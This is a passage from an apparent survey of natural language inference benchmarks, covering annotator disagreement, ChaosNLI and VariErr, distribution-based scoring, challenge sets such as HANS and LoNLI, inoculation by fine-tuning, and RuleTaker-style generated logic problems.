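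If annotators all have the same answer in mind and their ratings differ only through error, the ratings should form a single hump around that answer, wider for harder pairs. If a pair has two common readings, there should be two humps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside 10 ratings, fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several curves to the rest, and checked which better predicted those 10. A second hump that reflected only chance would have made the predictions worse, which rarely happened.

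For most sentence pairs, the ratings formed a single cluster, but for about 20 percent of pairs, a second cluster contained more than a fifth of the ratings. Annotators disagreed on one such pair over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and on another over whether what somebody "confesses" must be true.

Giving people more context did not reduce disagreement in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment. They made new pairs by replacing one word in a Wikipedia sentence, then showed people the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph as the premise. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one example, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After they had read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group leaned towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed with neutral.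 Fatigue from reading long texts could explain some of the extra variance, but it shouldn't by itself produce two peaks in the ratings.

Workers were told to give their "best judgment" of how likely the hypothesis was, but not which kinds of inference to allow. The experiment therefore shows that people differ in lasting ways when they decide this for themselves. They might differ less with a strict definition to apply.

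Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, kept the usual three labels and collected 100 votes per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI. With so many workers, careless answers could easily be mistaken for real disagreement, so Nie and colleagues tested the workers on pairs where more than 95 percent of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. About 40 percent of the workers failed the entry test. About one in ten of the later pairs was a hidden check, and anyone who scored below 75 percent on these had to stop.

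The new majority label differed from the original gold label for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. Nie and colleagues relabelled only pairs on which no more than three of the original five annotators had agreed, so these figures exaggerate the problem if quoted without that selection rule. The changed labels make up 3.8 percent of the full SNLI development set and 5.1 percent of the full MultiNLI development set. These shares are minimums, because nobody relabelled the other pairs.

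Three of the pairs show what the extra votes can do (E is entailment, N neutral and C contradiction):

| Premise | Hypothesis | First 5 votes | Next 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety with the parachute | 3 E, 2 N | 50 E, 50 N |
| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones | A woman is listening to music | 3 E, 2 N | 93 N, 7 E |
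| He saw Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of pistols | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols | 3 N, 2 E | 94 E, 5 N, 1 C |

The extra votes moved the label to the strict answer in the headphones example, where the strict answer allows for headphones being silent. In the pistols example, they moved it away from the strict answer, which allows for somebody cocking a pistol as a bluff. More votes give a better estimate of what people think, but that isn't always what follows from the text.

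### How a system can "beat humans"

If a pair receives 55 votes for entailment, 40 for neutral and 5 for contradiction, its gold label is entailment. The average annotator matches that label 55 percent of the time, while a system that always predicts the most popular label matches it every time. If half of a test consists of pairs like this and all annotators agree on the other half, the average annotator will score 77.5 percent and the system 100 percent.

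The system can score 22.5 points above humans without reasoning any better than they do. It only has to predict the most popular answer, which it can learn to do from a large training set of majority labels.

A majority vote would also be a fairer measure of human performance. Nie and colleagues recruited a second group, who gave 100 new votes to each of 200 pairs from SNLI and 200 from MultiNLI. The second group's majority matched the first group's on 94 percent of the SNLI pairs and 86 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. A system that scores above 86 percent on disputed MultiNLI pairs like these may just be good at predicting one particular panel's majority label.

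Majority labels can also penalise careful reasoning. In one ChaosNLI pair, the premise is that most of the magazine *Slate* won't appear next week, the last of its three usual summer weeks off. The hypothesis is that *Slate* won't be published much this summer. The votes were 62 for entailment, 31 for neutral and 7 for contradiction. A system that answers "neutral" because three weeks are only part of a summer gets no credit.

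Disputed pairs matter most when a benchmark is close to saturation. The models that Nie and colleagues tested in 2020 scored about 90 percent on the pairs annotators agreed on most and about 50 percent on those they agreed on least. When most of the remaining errors are on disputed pairs, a gain of a point or two may mean only that a system has become better at guessing which label won a close vote.

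### Probability ratings and distributions

One response to disagreement is to have annotators rate how likely the hypothesis is instead of choosing one of three labels. The ratings record each annotator's doubt, but they don't resolve disagreement between annotators, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski point out is a separate matter. Two people can disagree just as much with a slider as with labels, and a published average, like UNLI's, hides their disagreement.

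Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) object in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* that it is often unclear what a rating means. Suppose annotators are told that a man is painting and asked how likely it is that he is drawing. Somebody might say 50 percent because many people use the two words interchangeably, while others would insist on the difference. The number then reflects uncertainty about the words, not about what the man is doing.

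Rating scales also work poorly for tests of logic. One five-point scale that Kalouli and colleagues discuss runs from "impossible" to "very likely" and has no level for certainty, so annotators can't use it to record an entailment.

A second response is to keep the labels but make the whole distribution of votes the target. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski and Nie and colleagues both recommend this. The score is then a distance between the annotators' distribution p and the system's distribution q. Nie and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon distance:

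JSD(p, q) = √[ ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ]

Here m is the average of p and q, and KL(p‖m) is the sum of pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) over the three labels. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

For the pair with votes of 55, 40 and 5, p = (0.55, 0.40, 0.05). If a system is certain of entailment, q = (1, 0, 0).

1. The average is m = (0.775, 0.20, 0.025).
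2. KL(p‖m) = 0.55 × log₂(0.55 / 0.775) + 0.40 × log₂(2) + 0.05 × log₂(2) ≈ 0.178.
3. KL(q‖m) = log₂(1 / 0.775) ≈ 0.368.
4. The mean of the two is 0.273, and its square root is 0.52.

A second system that gives entailment 40 percent, neutral 55 percent and contradiction 5 percent is at a distance of only 0.13. But its top answer is neutral, so it gets no credit for accuracy, while the first system gets full credit. The two measures rank the systems in opposite orders. (How closely language models match human distributions is a matter for the section on deciding what a score supports.)

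Even two groups of people don't reach a distance of 0. Nie and colleagues' groups were about 0.06 apart on SNLI pairs and 0.07 on MultiNLI pairs. With 100 votes, a share of 55 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so small differences in distance on a single pair mean little. Collecting that many votes is also expensive. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten judgements, so 100 votes cost about $5 per pair, or $50,000 for a test set of 10,000 pairs.

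A label distribution also counts annotators' mistakes as disagreement. The ChaosNLI workers' accuracy on the check items levelled off at about 92 percent, so 5 votes out of 100 for contradiction could easily be mistakes. A system scored against the distribution still gets credit for predicting those votes.

### Using explanations to find errors

Researchers can separate mistakes from legitimate variation by asking annotators to explain their labels and later asking whether they still accept those explanations. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. In the first round, four annotators gave each pair one or more labels and explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one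 made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation.

In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints (advertising inserts printed in advance) might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the text gives no maximum, and both stood by this. Another chose entailment, and a fourth chose contradiction because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". These last two later rejected their own explanations, so neutral is the only label left.

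Of the 878 labels, 129 (15 percent) turned out to be errors. After annotators withdrew their mistakes, the average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so plenty of disagreement remained. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Some rise was likely because annotators had removed labels they no longer believed in.

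The test measures whether annotators stand by their reasons, not whether those reasons are right. In the newspaper example, two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction even though its writer had rejected it. If one of them had written it, contradiction would have counted as legitimate variation. But a minimum price doesn't rule out a higher one, so the contradiction label is wrong on a strict definition.

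Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds of this procedure. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) replaced the annotators in both rounds with four open language models of about 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote explanations for each possible label of the same 500 pairs, then scored their own explanations from 0 to 1. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold.

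The first step alone was useless for finding errors, because three of the four models produced explanations for all three labels on almost every pair. The scoring step helped, especially when a model saw the competing explanations together. Raising the threshold to about 0.8 generally brought the remaining labels closer to the ChaosNLI votes, but raising it further moved them away again. Zuo and colleagues also found that removing the errors detected by models improved a training set more than removing those detected by people. But they judged improvement by how well the trained system matched human votes, so the result doesn't show that the models are better at recognising invalid inferences.

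Annotators' explanations also show that people can choose the same label for different reasons, or different labels for the same reason. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted the explanations in VariErr and in LiveNLI, a set of 122 MultiNLI pairs explained by crowd workers, into eight kinds, such as word meaning, background knowledge and "absence of mention". On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in the kinds of reason people gave was 0.76 for VariErr pairs on which all four annotators chose the same label, and 0.50 for pairs on which they used all three labels. The corresponding figures for LiveNLI were 0.62 and 0.54, so agreement on the label there was very weak evidence that annotators had similar reasons.

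Annotators' individual habits also contribute to disagreement. One VariErr annotator chose neutral for 44 percent of their labels, while another labelling the same pairs chose it for nearly 60 percent.

In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, two annotators both relied on the fact that the premise doesn't mention something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. They read the text the same way but differed on whether to treat what it leaves out as unknown (the open-world convention) or false (the closed-world convention). A sentence in the instructions could have settled this.

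### Separate labels for logic and common sense

Kalouli and colleagues think that much disagreement arises because annotators have to choose between strict logic and common sense, and different people choose differently. For example, most people would accept that a woman who is cutting a tomato is slicing it, but strictly the pair is neutral, because she may be cutting it into cubes. Kalouli and colleagues therefore give each pair a single logical label, a range of common-sense labels on which people may differ, and, if needed, labels that would make no sense.

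They tried this on SICK, whose labels they were also correcting. They accepted about two thirds of the labels automatically and annotated the other 3,138 pairs by hand. Of these, 307 received different labels for logic and for common sense. The original labels appear to be closer to common sense, since a RoBERTa model trained on them matched the common-sense label on 48 percent of the test pairs where the two labels differ and the logical label on 36 percent.

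However, their "logical" label isn't purely logical, because they still assume, wherever possible, that both sentences describe the same event. "A man is walking" therefore counts as contradicting "A woman is walking".

Kalouli and colleagues also tried the scheme on crowd workers, using 100 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI. Ten people labelled each pair twice, once as a judge in court and once as a person on the street. For 38 pairs, including the *Slate* pair, the majority chose neutral as judges and entailment as people on the street. The two majorities were the same for 45 pairs, and the remaining 17 showed other combinations, including ties.

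So people with no training in logic can tell the two standards apart. But asking for two answers may encourage people to give different ones, and Kalouli and colleagues analyse only the majorities. If their explanation is right, the ten "judges" should agree with each other more than ChaosNLI's voters did. Kalouli and colleagues have released all the annotations, so others can check this. Annotation takes an estimated one and a half times as long as usual, which seems reasonable.

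### Do logical words cause the disagreement?

If people disagreed because they found the logic difficult, they should disagree most often on sentences with words such as "not", "few", "most" and "only". These words change which inferences are valid, as "no" does in the FraCaS problem about delegates.

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested this on the 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. A program sorted the hypotheses into 2,558 with no such word and 555 with at least one. Choi measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone agrees and about 1.58 bits when the votes split evenly over three labels. (The pair with votes of 55, 40 and 5 has an entropy of 1.22 bits.)

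Annotators disagreed slightly more about hypotheses with logical words. If one hypothesis with a logical word and one without were picked at random, the first would have the higher entropy roughly 64 percent of the time. This small difference is uncertain because the program sometimes misclassifies sentences, and the most damaging kind of error could make the difference negligible. Logical structure explained only 3 to 5 percent of the variation in entropy between pairs. Choi also did not find more errors, or more explanations that cite a logical conflict, among the VariErr pairs with logical words.

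Many disputed pairs are logically simple. In one pair, the premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some are very unhelpful. Annotators cast 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction. They probably differed over what a writer suggests by saying that offices "can be" helpful.

Entropy measures how much annotators agree, and people can agree on a fallacy, so low entropy does not show that they handle logical words well. ChaosNLI also contains only pairs that annotators had already disagreed on, which makes it harder to see how disputed pairs differ from the rest.

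### Is the task ill-defined, or is inference graded?

Persistent disagreement could mean that the task is too vague to test logic, or that everyday inference comes in degrees and never suited single labels. Degrees alone can't explain what Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found, because the ratings for a fifth of their sentence pairs had two peaks. If people differed only in how confident to be, the ratings for each pair should have spread widely around one peak.

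The vagueness of the task explains more of the disagreement. Annotators who give the same reason for different labels, or who answer one way as judges and another way in everyday life, are applying different definitions. Better instructions would remove some of this disagreement, but probably not all. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis's three experts had strict instructions for the RTE problems and still disagreed about which assumptions to accept.

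None of this makes logical consequence itself a matter of opinion, once the sentences are unambiguous and the background knowledge is written down.

How to treat disagreement therefore depends on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. If the claim is that a system understands texts as ordinary readers do, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski are right that the target should be the whole distribution of annotators' judgments, preferably after annotators have had a chance to withdraw their mistakes. For example, a system that summarises news for the public should be able to predict that a third of readers will take a sentence differently. Kalouli and colleagues' two labels suit a builder who wants to use the same sentences for both kinds of claim.

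A benchmark meant to support claims about logical reasoning needs one correct answer for each item, based on a stated definition, and disagreement is a reason to inspect the item. The annotators' explanations may reveal an ambiguous word to replace or a missing premise to add. Deleting every disputed item would remove inferences that are disputed only because many people get them wrong, and a test of logic needs those. FraCaS problems like 065, on which people in the Gothenburg pilot varied most, would be among the first deleted.

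## Testing one inference pattern at a time

An average score can hide large differences in how well a model handles each kind of inference. One sign of this is that the model scores well on one dataset but not on another for the same task.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six neural networks on SNLI, MultiNLI or both, then tested them on a dataset they hadn't trained on. Accuracy was on average 24.9 points lower than on test data from the training dataset. BERT had the smallest average drop of the six:

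| BERT trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MultiNLI | Tested on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |

On SICK, BERT did no better than always giving the most common label, but part of the drop comes from differences in how SICK and MultiNLI label pairs. In one SICK pair, one sentence describes a cowboy riding a horse around a barrel and the other describes a cowgirl doing the same. The gold label is neutral. BERT answered contradiction, which is correct under MultiNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Without SICK, the average drop is about 17 points.

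Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results don't favour MultiNLI as training data, although they conclude that training on several genres helps. They reason that BERT lost only 3.6 points when it was trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, but 14.9 points in the other direction. MultiNLI is the harder test, though, so any model moving to it will lose more. It is fairer to compare models on the same test. BERT scored 10 points lower on SNLI if it had trained on MultiNLI instead of SNLI, and 8.5 points lower on MultiNLI if it had trained on SNLI instead. The other five models show the same pattern.

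Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that the systems had learned the patterns of particular datasets instead of a general notion of inference. This is plausible for the models of 2018, but a drop in the total score doesn't show which inferences the systems got wrong.

### Changing a single word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced a single word or short phrase in each to make a hypothesis. For example, they changed "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction by SNLI's standard. People find these pairs easier than SNLI's own, but three networks trained on SNLI scored 22 to 33 points lower on them.

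One of the three, ESIM, scored 66 percent overall. It was right on 96 percent of the pairs that swapped colours, 21 percent of those that swapped ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th", and 3 percent of those that swapped planets. It scored 40 percent when the two swapped words had never appeared together in a contradiction during training, and 98.5 percent when they had done so at least 100 times. ESIM had evidently learned many of these contrasts one word pair at a time.

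The total score is also a poor summary here because contradictions make up 87 percent of the test. A program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system in the study.

This failure had disappeared by 2020, when Richardson, Hu and colleagues reported in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* that BERT scored 94 percent on the same test after fine-tuning on SNLI alone. ESIM was trained on the same pairs, so BERT's advantage probably came from its pretraining on a large amount of ordinary text.

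Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) show in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* that a severe weakness can have little effect on an average score. The best model they tested scored 74 percent on MultiNLI but only 15 percent on pairs that differed by an antonym, such as "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". Yet antonyms accounted for only about 5 percent of its errors on MultiNLI, so they lowered its accuracy there by little more than one point. Another model scored 71 percent on MultiNLI and 36 percent on the antonym pairs. This comparison is slightly biased against the first model, because Naik and colleagues chose what to test by studying its mistakes.

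### How to build a challenge set

A challenge set is a test built to isolate one inference pattern or one suspected shortcut. The best-known example for NLI is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three shortcuts:

| Shortcut: assume that a premise entails... | A pair where this works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap:** any hypothesis made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
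| **Subsequence:** any unbroken string of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| **Constituent:** any complete grammatical unit in it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

Their method works for other shortcuts too:

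1. **Define the shortcut precisely enough to predict an answer to every item.** A model that relies on lexical overlap will answer "entailment" to every pair in the table.
2. **Check whether the training data rewards it.** In MultiNLI's training data, lexical overlap gives the right label for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut.
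3. **Write templates where the shortcut works and templates where it fails.** HANS has five of each for every shortcut. With only the second kind, a program that always answered "not entailed" would get full marks.
4. **Choose words that don't give the answer away.** In HANS, the nouns and verbs combine freely, so "The lawyer visited the doctors" is as plausible as the reverse. The verbs are also common in MultiNLI, so a failure is unlikely to mean that the model didn't know the word.
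5. **Have people answer a sample.** Three linguists averaged 97 percent on HANS.

A program then filled each of the 30 templates 1,000 times. Each pair has one of two labels, entailment or non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction.

BERT, which scored 84 percent on MultiNLI, averaged 98 percent on the templates where the shortcuts work and 12 percent on those where they fail. It answered "entailment" almost every time, but judged only by its combined score of 55 percent, it would appear to be guessing. Three older networks averaged between 1 and 6 percent on the templates where the shortcuts fail.

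Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76 percent, but they did about equally well on both labels, so their mistakes don't seem to come from the same shortcuts.

Even the 12 percent figure combines very different results. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", BERT correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed about half the time, but it never did so for "The lawyer danced".

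### Monotonicity: "all dogs" and "all small dogs"

Most of HANS tests whether a model can work out who did what. Words such as "all" and "no" pose a different problem because they determine which changes of wording keep a sentence true. In the FraCaS example about delegates, dropping "on time" was valid after "some" but not after "no".

The term for this is monotonicity. A position in a sentence is upward monotone if replacing the word there with a more general one always gives an entailed sentence. It is downward monotone if replacing the word with a more specific one does. Richardson and colleagues use the premise "All dogs chased some cat":

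1. "Dogs" is in a downward position, because "all" covers every kind of dog. The premise therefore entails "All small dogs chased some cat".
2. The premise doesn't entail "All animals chased some cat", because the horses may have stayed out of it. That pair is neutral.
3. "Cat" is in an upward position, so the premise entails "All dogs chased some animal".
4. The premise doesn't entail "All dogs chased some small cat", because the cats may all have been large.

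Other quantifiers behave differently:

| Premise | Entailed change to the noun | Entailed change to the verb |
|---|---|---|
| All dogs danced. | All poodles danced. | All dogs moved. |
| Some dogs danced. | Some animals danced. | Some dogs moved. |
| No dogs danced. | No poodles danced. | No dogs waltzed. |
| Exactly five dogs danced. | None in either direction | None in either direction |

Two reversals cancel out. "Nobody without a dog came" entails "Nobody without an animal came", because "nobody" and "without" each reverse the direction.

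These items make a good test because a shortcut that works on SNLI fails on them. SNLI's workers often wrote true captions by using more general words, so a model can do well there by treating a more general hypothesis as entailed. But after "all" or "no", replacing the noun with a more specific one, rather than a more general one, produces an entailed sentence.

In their monotonicity data, Richardson and colleagues treat "All dogs danced" as entailing "Some dogs danced". In first-order logic this follows only if there are dogs, since "All dogs danced" is true when there are none. A solver would therefore label the pair neutral, so anyone using a solver to build a benchmark should add the premise that dogs exist.

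### Semantic fragments and LoNLI

Richardson and colleagues generated eight datasets, which they call semantic fragments. Each covers a small part of English for which explicit rules determine the labels. Two cover monotonicity, one simple and one with more quantifiers and longer sentences. The others cover negation, "and", quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives. In the conditional fragment, for example, "Dave visited Israel" and "if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia" together entail that Bill visited Russia. If the first premise is instead that Dave didn't visit Israel, the label is neutral.

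After training on SNLI and MultiNLI, BERT scored 91 percent on SNLI, but only 63 percent on the monotonicity fragments and 47 percent on the other six. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 34 percent on both groups.

Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021), in *LoNLI*, covered more ground, with 17 types of reasoning, 363 templates and 1,000 pairs per template. RoBERTa scored 90 percent on MultiNLI and 68 percent on LoNLI. DeBERTa, a later model, scored 91 and 70 percent. Both did well on word meaning, syntax and presupposition, and worse on comparatives, quantifiers, space, time and numbers. Two kinds of item defeated every model tested:

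- **Too little information.** If Ana and Ben are both taller than Carl, it doesn't follow that Ana is taller than Ben.
- **A misleading string of words.** "Sue but not Harry is a dentist" contradicts "Harry is a dentist", but the premise contains the hypothesis word for word. This is HANS's subsequence shortcut again.

Accuracy also varied within templates. On one template, it ranged from 0 percent for male names with "engineer" to 77 percent for female names with "singer", though the profession does not affect the logic.

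LoNLI's 363,000 pairs provide much less evidence than 363,000 independent problems would, because pairs from the same template differ only in a few words. The benchmark's size can therefore make scores look more precise than they are, and the number of templates a model passes is a more useful figure. Implicature scores also need separate treatment, because LoNLI counts "not all" as following from "some".

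Scores for the same type of reasoning may not be comparable across tests. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) surveyed diagnostic datasets and found no standard list of phenomena to cover and no agreed names for them. Anyone comparing two "quantifier" scores should therefore read the test items first.

### Fine-tuning on a few challenge items

A model that fails a challenge set may be unable to learn the pattern, or its training data may never have required it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to tell these apart in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. They fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge items, then test it on other challenge items and on the original test set. There are three main outcomes:

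| Challenge score | Original score | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to the original level | Stays about the same | The original training data lacked variety |
| Stays low | Stays about the same | The model has a basic weakness |
| Rises or stays low | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in their clues or label proportions |

BERT's results on the semantic fragments fit the first row. With at most 3,000 training items per fragment, it reached about 98 percent on both groups, while its MultiNLI score fell by only 1.3 points.

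An older network called Decomposable Attention illustrates the second explanation. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "The senators mentioned the artist" from "The artist mentioned the senators", no matter how many examples it trains on. It reached only 72 percent on the six logic fragments and lost 6.7 points on MultiNLI.

*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the third outcome for RoBERTa on inferences from tables. Fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its accuracy on altered items but reduced it on the original tests.

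The outcome can depend on how the researchers fine-tune. Richardson and colleagues trained many versions of each model with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. They kept the version M with the highest value of

½ × [S_frag(M) + S_orig(M)],

where S_frag is its score on the fragment and S_orig its score on the original task. Versions chosen less carefully often forgot the original task. A fall in the original score may therefore reflect poor settings instead of a conflict between the datasets.

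A rise in the challenge score is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned the templates, or clues in them, instead of the inference. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the fragments scored 49 percent on the logic group and 57 percent on monotonicity, well above the 34 percent from always guessing the most common label. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports that Liu and colleagues suspected their own fine-tuning on question answering had fitted the model to artifacts in the challenge set.

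The best evidence on this comes from HANS. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to BERT's training data, and it then did very well on HANS. When they repeated the experiment with some templates held back, BERT handled some of those correctly, so it had learned more than a list of templates. But on passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", its accuracy fell from 100 percent to 0. The training data still contained passives labeled "non-entailment", and BERT had probably learned to give that label to every passive, replacing one shortcut with another. A test on familiar templates wouldn't have revealed this. Anyone using this method should hold back whole templates, including some where the original shortcut gives the right answer.

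### Measuring how much a dataset depends on logic

Challenge sets test models, but a builder may also want to know whether an existing dataset requires logical reasoning. Reading the items isn't enough to tell because, as *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021) points out, whether a question requires a skill also depends on the rest of the dataset. A question that seems to require working out what "she" refers to may be answerable without doing so if the dataset contains annotation artifacts.

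In *To What Extent Do Natural Language Understanding Datasets Correlate to Logical Reasoning?*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2022) propose two measures. Both use BERT and RuleTaker's questions about simple facts and rules, on which random guessing would score 50 percent.

**Significance** is whether the dataset contains enough material to learn logical reasoning from. They train BERT on the dataset, freeze it, then train only a final classification layer on RuleTaker and test the model there. A score of at least 55 percent counts as significant.

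**Dependence** is how much the dataset's task relies on logical reasoning:

1. Train BERT on the dataset's text without its labels.
2. Make a copy and train it on RuleTaker as well.
3. Freeze both versions and train only a final classification layer for each on the dataset's own task.
4. Call the first version's accuracy R₂ and the second's R₃. Dependence is 100 × (R₃ − R₂) / R₃.

For MultiNLI, R₂ is 64.16 and R₃ is 70.61, so dependence is 100 × 6.45 / 70.61, or about 9.1. The table shows five of their 11 datasets, with dependence calculated from the reported accuracies. (The paper prints slightly different values for SNLI and QASC.)

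| Dataset | Score on RuleTaker | R₂ | R₃ | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 60.4 | 70.4 | 78.9 | 10.7 |
| MultiNLI | 61.3 | 64.2 | 70.6 | 9.1 |
| QASC (science questions) | 58.4 | 55.4 | 65.4 | 15.3 |
| ReClor (logic questions from admission tests) | 58.2 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 2.3 |
| Winogrande (what a word refers to) | 50.8 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 2.6 |

These figures are weak support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that SNLI and MultiNLI depend relatively strongly on logical reasoning. SNLI's score of 60 percent on RuleTaker is only 10 points above chance, while BERT reaches 99 percent when trained fully on RuleTaker. The dependence measure also lacks a control. Training on RuleTaker teaches BERT to compare a statement with a text, which helps on SNLI whether or not logic is involved. Training another copy on a comparison task without logic would show how much of the gain comes from learning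 to compare.

ReClor's low result is easier to explain. Its questions come from exams meant to test logical reasoning, but both versions of BERT scored close to chance on them. If a model can't do a task at all, extra training in logic may make little difference to its score. Li and colleagues therefore describe dependence as a lower bound. The measure also covers only one form of reasoning, in which several conditions together imply a conclusion, so it could miss a dataset's reliance on quantifiers or comparatives.

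In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019) remove the features of a text that a skill relies on and check whether a model can still answer the question correctly. If it can, the question didn't require the skill. For example, a model that still labels a pair correctly with the words shuffled didn't need word order. This approach identifies individual items that a benchmark builder could replace, which a single figure for the whole dataset can't do.

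### Results with recent language models

The HANS and LoNLI scores above are from 2019 and 2021, so they aren't evidence about the far more capable models of 2026. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025) tested whether language models benefit from help with word meanings. They looked up how the words in a premise and hypothesis are related, for example that a dog is an animal, and added this to the prompt. Accuracy rose by about 10 percent for some models, most clearly on pairs that aren't entailments.

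The improvement doesn't prove that the models lacked the knowledge, because the prompts sorted word relations into "compatible" and "incompatible", which is a strong hint about the label. The hint can be wrong, since the scheme treats a move to a more specific word as incompatible. That is correct for "A dog is jumping", which doesn't entail "A poodle is jumping", but wrong for "All dogs are jumping", which entails "All poodles are jumping".

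HANS results would be weaker evidence about a current model than they were about models in 2019, because theSENTENCES and templates have been public for years and may have been in the model's training data. New templates with the same design would better test whether the model still relies on the shortcuts HANS was built to detect.

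## Generating problems from formal logic

HANS and the semantic fragments use templates to test one inference pattern at a time. A program can also generate problems that require a system to combine facts and rules over several steps. The labels come from the rules of a formal logic, so annotators don't have to vote on them.

### One problem, step by step

RuleTaker set the pattern for most later benchmarks of this kind. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) describes how a program generates each problem. The example below is a small part of one.

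1. **Choose a fragment of logic.** RuleTaker allows facts, such as "Bob is big", and rules with one or more conditions and a single conclusion. Both can contain "not", but there is no "or" and no "some".
2. **Sample the premises.** The program picks 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random. Suppose that it picks the facts big(Bob) and round(Bob), and four rules that apply to any person x:
   - big(x) → rough(x)
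   - young(x) and round(x) → kind(x)
   - round(x) and big(x) → blue(x)
   - rough(x) → green(x)
3. **Compute the labels.** The program applies the rules until they yield nothing new. Bob is big and round, so he is rough and blue. He is rough, so he is green. "Bob is green" takes two rules, so its depth is 2. The rule about kindness never applies, because nothing establishes that Bob is young.
4. **Put the formulas into words.** Templates turn the rules into simple English sentences. The first rule, for example, becomes "Big people are rough."
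5. **Balance the questions.** The program writes equal numbers of the four kinds of question in the table below, up to 12 in total for a problem with a maximum depth of 2.

| Kind of question | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the rules prove | Bob is green. | True |
| The negation of such a fact | Bob is not green. | False |
| A fact that they don't prove | Bob is kind. | False |
| The negation of such a fact | Bob is not kind. | True |

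(The last two labels assume a closed world. In an open world, both would be "unknown".)

Clark and colleagues included the last kind of question for variety, but it also removes a clue to the answer. Without it, "not" would appear only in false questions, so a classifier could mark any question containing the word as false without reading the premises.

A general-purpose solver computes the same labels by looking for contradictions. It adds "Bob is not green" to the premises and finds that they can't all be true together, so "Bob is green" follows. Adding either "Bob is kind" or "Bob is not kind" produces no contradiction, so the premises don't determine whether Bob is kind.

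The labels are reliable only if the program is. Tafjord and colleagues found a bug in the part of RuleTaker's generator that was meant to exclude certain circular rules. For example, in a closed world with the rules "If Bob is not kind then he is rough" and "If Bob is not rough then he is kind", Bob could be rough or kind, and the rules don't determine which. A few such problems got into the data, which gave Tafjord and colleagues another reason to regenerate it. As a further check on the new version, *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) compares its rules with two separate implementations based on different kinds of solver.

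### Five benchmarks compared

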